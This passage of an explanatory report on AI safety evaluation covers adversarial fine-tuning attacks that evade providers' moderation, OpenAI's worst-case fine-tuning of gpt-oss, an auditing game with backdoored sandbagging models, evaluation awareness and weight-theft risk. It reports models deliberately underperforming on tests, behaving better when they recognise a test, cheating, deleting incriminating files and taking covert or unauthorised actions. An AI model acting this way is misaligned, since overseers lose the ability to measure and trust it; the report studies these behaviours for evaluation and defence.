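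Screening individual examples can miss a harmful dataset, because the dataset need not contain any example that looks harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets tested. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples were malicious, the tool flagged some of the harmless examples and none of the malicious ones. The filter on the fine-tuning service may well be stronger than the public tool, which would explain why that filter caught disguised examples in the other study.

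An attacker who gets past these checks can make a closed model give specific, high-quality answers to nearly any harmful request. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) demonstrated this through developers' own services, using fine-tuning that makes a model especially susceptible to particular jailbreak prompts. A version of the same method was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 open models in TamperBench.

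Defences that fail for open-weight models may still be useful when customers fine-tune through a provider, because they have to work within limits. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which resembles what someone might get past a provider's screening. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, none of the defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82. Booster helped less against the weakened attack on Llama-3-8B, where it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

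If the provider's checks fail, a fine-tuning customer can, in the worst case, make a model almost as willing to answer harmful requests as someone with the weights could. If the checks work, the model may be little more willing to answer that customer than it is to answer an ordinary user. The published tests mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so they are weak evidence about the services that developers offer in late 2026. To estimate the risk for a current service, an evaluator would have to submit disguised datasets to it with all the checks switched on, and allow for an attacker who tries again under a new account after each rejection.

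## Estimating the worst case before releasing weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it must first estimate what others could do by altering them. Earlier reports on open models such as Llama and Gemma mostly gave the rate at which the released version refused harmful requests. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI instead fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, which its researchers called malicious fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered model generally still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. Removing refusals produced by far the largest rise in any score, and further training added little.

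### The assumed attacker

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could push the model over the threshold it calls "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The simulated attacker has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The attacker also has good software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and is trained to favour the approaches that scored well.

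That last assumption depends more on skill than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which a seven-figure budget could cover, although a newcomer would also have to pay for data, staff and failed experiments. Attackers who could build the model themselves don't need OpenAI's weights, so it makes sense to leave them out when estimating what the release adds.

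### Removing refusals and adding ability

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while working on a problem and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find.

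The study used four main biology tests. One requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The others cover hands-on laboratory knowledge, errors in published protocols, and errors in protocols that scientists wrote down for the test and had never put online. The table gives the score after each step. These scores come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a website's summary of the study. Another figure in the summary, for o3, conflicts with the study's own text, so small differences deserve little weight.

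| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Long answers on threats | Hands-on knowledge | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0% | 68.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 62.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Web browsing added | 66.9% | 75.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Biology training added | 71.5% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| OpenAI's expert benchmark | about 20% | 80% | 54% | 36.4% |

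The released model scored 0 on the long answers because it refused to give any. Removing refusals raised its score to 62.5%, about three times the expert benchmark. The model must already have had the knowledge, so none of this gain was new ability. Browsing added another 4.4 percentage points and biology training 4.6, which means that removing refusals accounted for 87% of the final score.

On the other three tests, removing refusals could hardly help, because most of the questions are harmless and the released model rarely refused them. Browsing raised the score for hands-on knowledge by 8.4 points, and biology training then added 0.3. The two scores for finding errors in protocols rose by only 1.7 and 2.7 points in total. The 1.7-point gain may be noise, because the test on published protocols has 108 questions, which gives a score near 25% a standard error of about 4 points. Even after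 training on this task specifically, the model reached only about half the expert benchmark on published protocols.

Extra training can also make a model worse. On a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, Papernotes reports a score of 42.2% for the version with refusals removed and 36.4% for the fully trained one. The test has 101 questions, so the drop could be due to chance, but a worst-case estimate should use the higher score either way.

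An attacker might gain more by teaching the model biology that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. To find out how much this mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little, and an attacker might gain little by reversing it. But Wallace and colleagues did not try reversing it, and they list further pretraining as one reason their estimate could be too low.

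### Training for hacking contests

For hacking, OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. It trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and university level, and gave it a command line and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

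On those challenges, the score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. In five harder exercises, which required a series of steps across a simulated network, every model scored 0% without hints.

Removing refusals did not improve performance because the released model had never refused a hacking task in these tests. Browsing did not help much either. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a command would take. A few more hacking exercises were unlikely to fix these because the model already had extensive training as an agent. Three other methods, including training on successful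 solutions from another model, added at most four points.

More attempts might achieve more than better training. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail together. If attempts are independent, $\alpha$ is 1; a smaller value means that each extra attempt helps less. Fitting the curve to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures would probably alert the owner of a live system. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program, with a downloaded model, could make all 367 attempts in private.

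### What a helpful-only model can replace

An evaluator could have measured much of this without holding the weights, by querying a helpful-only version of gpt-oss. On the long biology answers, that version would have scored 62.5, compared with the final 71.5. Adding a web browser would probably have raised the score to about 66.9. Someone who could also train the model further on biology gained a further 0.3 to 4.6 points on each of the four tests.

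Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 in the biology comparison as a rough upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to outside biologists, who worked through their own scenarios and judged how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

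A helpful-only version is less informative if refusals aren't the main limit on a model. In Che and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, fine-tuning restored suppressed knowledge that prompts could not reach. Training such a model only to comply might leave that knowledge suppressed, and an outside evaluator would then underestimate what a downloader could recover. A model with less prior training than gpt-oss might also gain more from further training in a dangerous field.

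The evaluator also has to rely on the developer to remove the refusals without damaging the model. The evaluator can easily check some of this through queries, by counting the remaining refusals and comparing the modified model with the original on harmless tests, as OpenAI did with GPQA.

### Comparing the model with what already exists

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by its marginal risk, meaning the harm that attackers could do with it beyond what existing models already allowed. In the notation used earlier, for an attacker with the weights and a set of existing open models $S_1,\dots,S_n$, this is

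$$\Delta=W(S_{\text{new}},A_{\text{weights}})-\max_j W(S_j,A_{\text{weights}}).$$

Both terms of the difference should be measured using the most dangerous version of a model that an attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. They tested its rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without further training, and used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals on the long biology answers. The rivals also had no web browser in these tests. These choices probably overstate the difference, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

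Even with these advantages, gpt-oss trailed on the long answers, where Papernotes reports 71.5% for the fine-tuned model, 76.8% for Qwen3 and 74.4% for DeepSeek. Its clearest lead was on unpublished protocols, where it scored 25.7% and the best rival scored 18.4%. Fine-tuning and browsing had raised its score there by only 2.7 points, so a similar rise for the rivals would not have closed the gap.

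To account for browsing, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average on outside tests run with SecureBio. They concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but did not significantly advance it.

OpenAI had planned to use DeepSeek as the main baseline for gpt-oss, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work and narrowed the gap. A developer can therefore make its own release look less significant by waiting for competitors to release their models first. If ten successive releases each add 3 points to the best score available, none of them looks important, but together they add 30. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

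The study's evidence on absolute risk came mainly from comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. On published protocols, o3 scored 39.2% and the fine-tuned gpt-oss 28.2%; on unpublished ones, they scored 32.2% and 25.7%. The two were nearly level on hands-on knowledge. In the study, gpt-oss was one point ahead, but in the model card o3 was ahead, perhaps because the study used a near-final version of gpt-oss.

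gpt-oss was worse than o3, but that was only moderately reassuring. In July 2025, a month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. o3 had already beaten the expert benchmarks on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published protocols. The judgement that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on its difficulty with that task.

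### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on the method before release: SecureBio, the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies hacking by AI agents. They submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) was narrow in scope. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. It did not repeat the fine-tuning or assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

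The review still improved the estimate. METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and several concerned the test on published protocols. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added the training data on protocol errors, which made the simulated attack more relevant to the ability the decision depended on.

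METR considered five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth, for clear criteria for rating a model High, only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore know that gpt-oss scored 28.2% on published protocols, but not what score would have stopped the release.

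The reviewers recommended that OpenAI test an attacker who uses two models, asking a strong closed model every question it will answer and gpt-oss the rest. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would have revealed little about malicious tasks. That is a reasonable objection to using those questions, but it leaves the combined attack unmeasured.

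SecureBio also ran its own tests, including design tasks and manual attempts to get harmful help. It found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but below o3 in reliability and depth. These tests provided useful independent evidence about the model OpenAI had produced, but did not show whether a different attacker could have produced a more dangerous one.

In November 2025, OpenAI said it had asked for a review of methods because few organisations outside the major AI companies could run fine-tuning on this scale. That is probably true of experiments costing millions of dollars. But much of the danger in the biology results appeared after refusal removal alone, and outside teams could have repeated that part because it costs far less. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says its conclusions did not change,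 but OpenAI made it remove a passage about the missing criteria that compared the draft and published versions of the study.

### An estimate that can go out of date

OpenAI chose both the attacker's methods and budget, and testing a single budget does not show whether spending more would have made the model more dangerous. Its researchers probably had better training software than most attackers, but their specialist dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only simple tools, although other researchers had already improved hacking results by having several AI agents divide up a task.

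Someone could also make the model more dangerous without meaning to. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then download that version and benefit from a much larger investment than they could afford. OpenAI treated this scenario as outside the scope of the review.

The skill required may also fall. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expertise in fine-tuning is a fragile barrier as AI agents do more of the engineering. Better models can also supply training data. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), fine-tuning open models on harmless answers from safeguarded frontier models recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capabilities. The worst case for a model can therefore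 rise after release even though its weights have not changed.

A developer can respond to such discoveries when its model is closed. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside tests showed that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing those copies.

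### Assessments since gpt-oss

There is no standard procedure for testing models before their weights are released. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier release, gpt-oss, that had undergone harmful fine-tuning tests. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called for making such tests a necessary step, along with audits by people with full access to the weights. They proposed basing the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing, including outside audits, while one well below them would need only simplified tests.

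Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, also describe how the company released its model GLM-5.3. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered broader access through a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In describing the release, Tse and colleagues do not say whether anyone fine-tuned the model before the weights were published. Staged access gives a developer time to act on problems that customers' queries reveal.

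Developers have sometimes cited the removal of dangerous material from training data as a reason why publishing weights is safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this kind of filtering on smaller, specialised models that work with proteins. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) reported that filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Researchers from Scale, Princeton, SecureBio and elsewhere reached a similar conclusion about open biology models such as Evo 2, which works with DNA. CITP Blog's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains that they used fine-tuning and probes of the models' internal layers to recover knowledge that filtering was supposed to have kept out.

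Other current assessments still measure refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get past the refusals. The index is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers. But an open-weight model can score well on it and still have a high worst-case risk, because people who download the model can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

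## Checking for abilities a model does not show

A safety evaluation can underestimate risk even if the evaluators try everything an attacker would try. The model may do worse on a test of dangerous skills than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. More tests of the same kind would repeat the error.

A model can sandbag without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can cause sandbagging by accident, for example by suppressing dangerous knowledge without removing it. A malicious developer could also train a model to fail safety tests. In either case, someone who downloads the model may be able to recover abilities that the evaluators missed.

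Taylor and colleagues tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging, and how much training the model helped them. Training brought back the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, but helped much less in distinguishing those models from models that were not sandbagging.

### An auditing game with five models

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. A red team prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

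Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The red team had fine-tuned both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform unless the input contained a secret trigger. Under the rules, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one test, which proved that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models were not sandbagging, although some had odd but harmless behaviors that the blue team might mistake for signs of it.

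In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and access to the weights, but it was not allowed to train the models or use gradients. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The team built its probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how the activations differed. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and was allowed to train the models. The table shows the probability the blue team assigned to each model sandbagging.

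| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

An answer counted as right if the team gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%. The team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model honest would have got three right. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the team was probably less sure than its probabilities suggest, but after the first phase it did name Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

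Most of the false alarms came from prompting and from reading transcripts. Honest models also improved after prompting, sometimes with prompts as irrelevant as Bible verses, though the team had expected a good prompt to help a sandbagging model far more than an honest one. Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference. The padding made Yew look larger, and the team found its ordinary mistakes suspicious because they expected better work from a model of its apparent size.

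The probes did better, giving Cedar clearly higher deception scores than any other model across many of the tests. However, harmless habits of other models also raised their scores, and Oak's probe failed the team's own checks. The blue team gave the probes little weight and missed Cedar. With activations alone, the team had good evidence against one of the two sandbagging models but no reliable way to tell that evidence from a false alarm.

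### Restoring an ability and proving that it was hidden

In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, solved a task from the test. The team fine-tuned the suspect model on that single example many times, then measured how much its test score rose. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it had with its secret trigger.

The team ran out of time to do the same for hacking challenges, the only tasks on which Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 points from the trigger.

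The score after training is usually the right one for a worst-case estimate, whatever caused the rise, because someone who downloads the model can also train it on one example. The main exception is when the example reveals the answers. For example, nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after training, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves.

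Proving that a model was sandbagging is harder, because models that aren't sandbagging also often score below their full ability. Training raised Baobab's score on a graduate-level science test by 10 points, so the blue team continued to suspect it, but the trusted reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The team also kept whichever stage of training produced the highest test score, which tends to exaggerate the gain for any model. A large gain is good evidence that the original score was too low, but only weak evidence that sandbagging was the cause.

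An evaluator deciding whether a model crosses a danger threshold doesn't need to know why the model underperforms on tests, but someone investigating whether a developer rigged it, or whether it has learned to deceive its testers, does. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into routinely training models on the tasks in their dangerous-capability tests, which would correct for both accidental and deliberate underperformance.

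The training has to be close to the task, though. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, although training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals but did not improve performance, and most scores fell. Testing a helpful-only model, which revealed most of what OpenAI found in gpt-oss, may therefore still miss an ability. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities by training models not to refuse, but often with examples much closer to the test.

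Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent to tell whether a model was sandbagging in any single case.

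The method that worked best, training the model on one correct example, does not require full weight access. A customer of a fine-tuning service could do it, as long as the provider's filters accepted an example of a dangerous task. An evaluator who can only send queries has no equivalent method. In the first phase, the blue team had the weights but was not allowed to train the model, and the weights were of little use.

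### How far the game's results reach

The increase from one correct verdict to two is very weak evidence that training improves detection. Only one blue team took part, it had extra time in the second phase, and its verdict on Oak went from right to wrong. The team would probably have done better if it had had time to train Oak on a hacking challenge and to train Yew at all.

The game also cannot measure how much access to the weights helps beyond querying the model, because the blue team had the weights in both phases. In an earlier trial game, a blue team using only transcripts and prompts caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. However, the red team had made those models easy to catch.

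The finding that one example restores a hidden ability is better supported, because it held for both sandbagging models and agrees with earlier studies. But both models came from the same base model, and the red team had planted the sandbagging directly. A model that decided for itself to underperform might be easier to catch, because it might reason about the decision in text. It might also be harder to correct, for example if it performed well whenever it seemed to be in training and underperformed otherwise. Evaluators also may not be able to write a correct example for an open-ended task such as research.

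Developers don't always use the access they have. To check Claude Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging in September 2026, Anthropic examined 800 transcripts from biology and hacking tests, 500 of them from a helpful-only version. A grading model rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is useful evidence against careless or openly reasoned sandbagging, which Taylor and colleagues think is more likely in today's models. But the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts either. Training Mythos 5.1 on one worked example from each test would have been a stronger check.

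### When a model recognises a test

Test recognition mainly affects how a model behaves, such as whether it cheats or deletes evidence. Such behavior may cause harm even without an attacker. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early case in which Claude 3 Opus, asked to find information in a long text, wrote that an out-of-place sentence was probably a test.

The problem has since made some results unusable. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

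Evaluators can measure some test recognition from a model's text. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted recognition, where a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answer, from prompted recognition, which is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. A model could also recognise a test without writing about it, and evaluators would need its activations to detect that.

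In April 2026, Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. In simulated scenarios, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it thought it was being tested, though it mostly didn't say so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. The scenarios were far more dramatic than ordinary coding, which may explain part of the difference.

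Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Given one benchmark prompt and one prompt from a real conversation, a probe at the best layer of each model picked out the benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time. But the probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and for most of the models they did no better than a random direction in the activations. Either the models recognised many tests without saying so, or the probe was partly detecting something else, such as the subject or style of benchmark questions.

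Models are recognising more often that they are being tested, at least in Anthropic's case. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) pointed out that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's test transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for this recognition, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the activations connect the recognition to a particular choice the model made. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

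In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and the experiment needed only queries. However, peralice calls the work very tentative and tried only this line, which had seemed the most telling change of wording in earlier tests.

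Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the activations suggested that the model thought its surroundings were fake, and the model then complied with a harmful request or took an unauthorised action. Counting these cases could overstate how often the model would do the same in a setting it thought was real.

### What happens when evaluators suppress recognition

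Adding the benchmark line shows what happens when a model is more certain that it is in a test. For a safety estimate, evaluators want to know what it does when it believes the situation is real. With access to activations, they can try to find out by steering, which changes an activation $h$ into

$$\tilde h = h+\lambda v,$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with recognising tests and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A negative $\lambda$ suppresses recognition. Evaluators can find $v$ in the same way as the refusal direction, using prompts that do and don't describe a test.

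Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives some of the clearest figures. Researchers suppressed several such directions, one at a time, in three sets of scenarios where the model could misbehave.

| Scenarios | Model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
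| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the artificial temptations, most directions produced misbehaviour in 5% of cases or fewer, and some produced none. Ten random directions of similar strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was probably not just damage from interfering with the model. Even the highest rate was below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in roughly 11% of cases without steering. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but had also improved for other reasons.

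An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. In simulated multi-turn conversations, steering mostly made the final model go along with harmful instructions. The model did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

The results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar. Suppressing test recognition in an early version moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Anthropic found little change in deception, power-seeking or attempts at self-preservation. The overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic again reported for Claude Sonnet 5, in June 2026, that the effects of test recognition on behaviour had so far been modest.

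The 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5 could be above or below the rate at which the model would misbehave in a real situation. Steering may not have fully stopped the model from recognizing the test, which would make the figure too low. The figure could also be too high, because it was the highest of several attempts and steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for this model when it misbehaves without steering.

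It is also hard to know what a direction represents. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models with features related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, raised test recognition about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. An evaluator who found only the scheming result might have misjudged why the model was looking for signs of a test.

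A sentence in the prompt can sometimes work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a particular marker when it takes a situation to be a test. Adding a statement that the situation was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering was less effective. Anyone with query access can add such a statement, but a more capable model might not believe it, and its text alone may not show whether it did.

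### Apollo Research's case for access to internals

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on queries to find out whether a model would deceive people or escape control. It says that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently when they do, often without mentioning the test in their written reasoning. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to assume that models always recognise tests and that this affects every query-only result.

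Its main evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the experiments used different sets of cases, but in both, covert actions were less common when the reasoning was present. Removing the reasoning raised the rate by 11 percentage points, while steering the final version of Sonnet 4.5 raised misbehaviour by at most 8 to 9 points in the three sets of scenarios used.

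The o3 experiment required editing the model's written reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot do, but it did not require access to activations or weights. It therefore supports giving evaluators more than query access, but does not show that they need the model's internals. To argue that they do, Apollo Research cites figures from Mythos Preview, where 6.5% of turns showed unspoken recognition and 0.8% showed recognition in text. If those figures are right, an evaluator who reads only the reasoning would miss most cases.

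It is still uncertain how far such readings can be trusted. When Anthropic compared its plain-language tool with a probe on Mythos Preview, the two agreed only weakly. Apollo Research evaluates models as a business, so it would benefit from the fuller access it argues for. Its argument is strongest where a developer has used steering in its own safety tests, because outsiders who can only send queries cannot check those results. In such cases, Apollo asks that external evaluators get equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. A developer could provide this access without handing over the weights, through a service that applies the steering on its own computers and returns the model's replies.

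## Turning the measurements into an estimate for a closed or an open system

The same test results lead to very different risk estimates depending on whether a developer publishes a model's weights or offers the model only as a service. One example is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which representation rerouting had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. Che and colleagues attacked this model with both prompts and tampering.

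### One model released in two ways

Before suppression, the model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice biology test. After it, the best prompt attack reached 0.28 and the best tampering attack reached 0.66. Guessing scores 0.25, so the share of the original knowledge that an attacker can get is

$$R=\frac{\text{score after attack}-0.25}{0.70-0.25}.$$

This gives $0.03/0.45\approx 7\%$ for prompts and $0.41/0.45\approx 91\%$ for tampering. The model already scored 0.26 before any attack, so prompts account for only part of the 7%. Always picking the longest answer scores 0.46 on this test. Even if we treat everything up to 0.46 as test-taking skill, tampering recovers $0.20/0.24\approx 83\%$ of the rest.

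For an open release, the relevant figure is 91%, since anyone can download the model and repeat the fine-tuning.

For a closed release, 7% applies to people who can only send prompts, and 91% applies to anyone who steals the weights. If $p$ is the chance of theft, the expected share is

$$E=(1-p)\,R_{\text{prompt}}+p\,R_{\text{tamper}}\approx 0.067+0.844\,p.$$

With $p=0.05$, the expected share is about 11%. The 5% is purely illustrative and is not an estimate for any company.

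| Assumed chance of theft | Expected share of knowledge recovered | Part of that share due to theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | none |
| 1% | 8% | 12% |
| 5% | 11% | 42% |
| 20% | 24% | 77% |
| 50% | 49% | 93% |
| 100% | 91% | all |

Once $p$ passes about 7%, preventing theft would lower the expected share more than a perfect defence against prompts would.

If the threat model includes theft of the weights, the worst case is that an attacker recovers 91% of the knowledge, however small $p$ is. The expected share of 11% averages that outcome with the 7% that prompts recover when the weights aren't stolen, so no attacker in this example gets 11%. A developer can use the expected share to decide how much to spend on security, but treating it as the worst case would underestimate what a thief recovers by a factor of eight.

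The average also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the knowledge recovered. If an attacker needs most of the missing knowledge to do anything dangerous, recovering 7% adds almost no risk, and only the theft term matters.

The same share $R$ can also correspond to very different risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. $R$ is relevant to the chance of success and the harm, but not to the number of attackers, which is where a theft and an open release differ most.

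### What is known about the chance of theft

A value of $p$ means little without a time period and a type of attacker. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined the usual scale for weight security, which has five levels based on the attackers a developer could keep out. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, uses its own version of the levels. In that version, a developer reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months.

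The 5% chance of theft adds up over repeated attempts. If such a group tried every two months and each attempt were independent, it would have a 26% chance of succeeding within a year ($1-0.95^6$), and the expected share in the example would rise to 29%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because both sides learn from failures. Still, "a 5% chance of theft" could refer to two months or to the whole life of a model, and these are very different levels of risk.

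Recent assessments suggest that the leading American developers can keep out criminals but not governments. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Level 3 is enough to stop cybercrime syndicates, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state-backed attackers. The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

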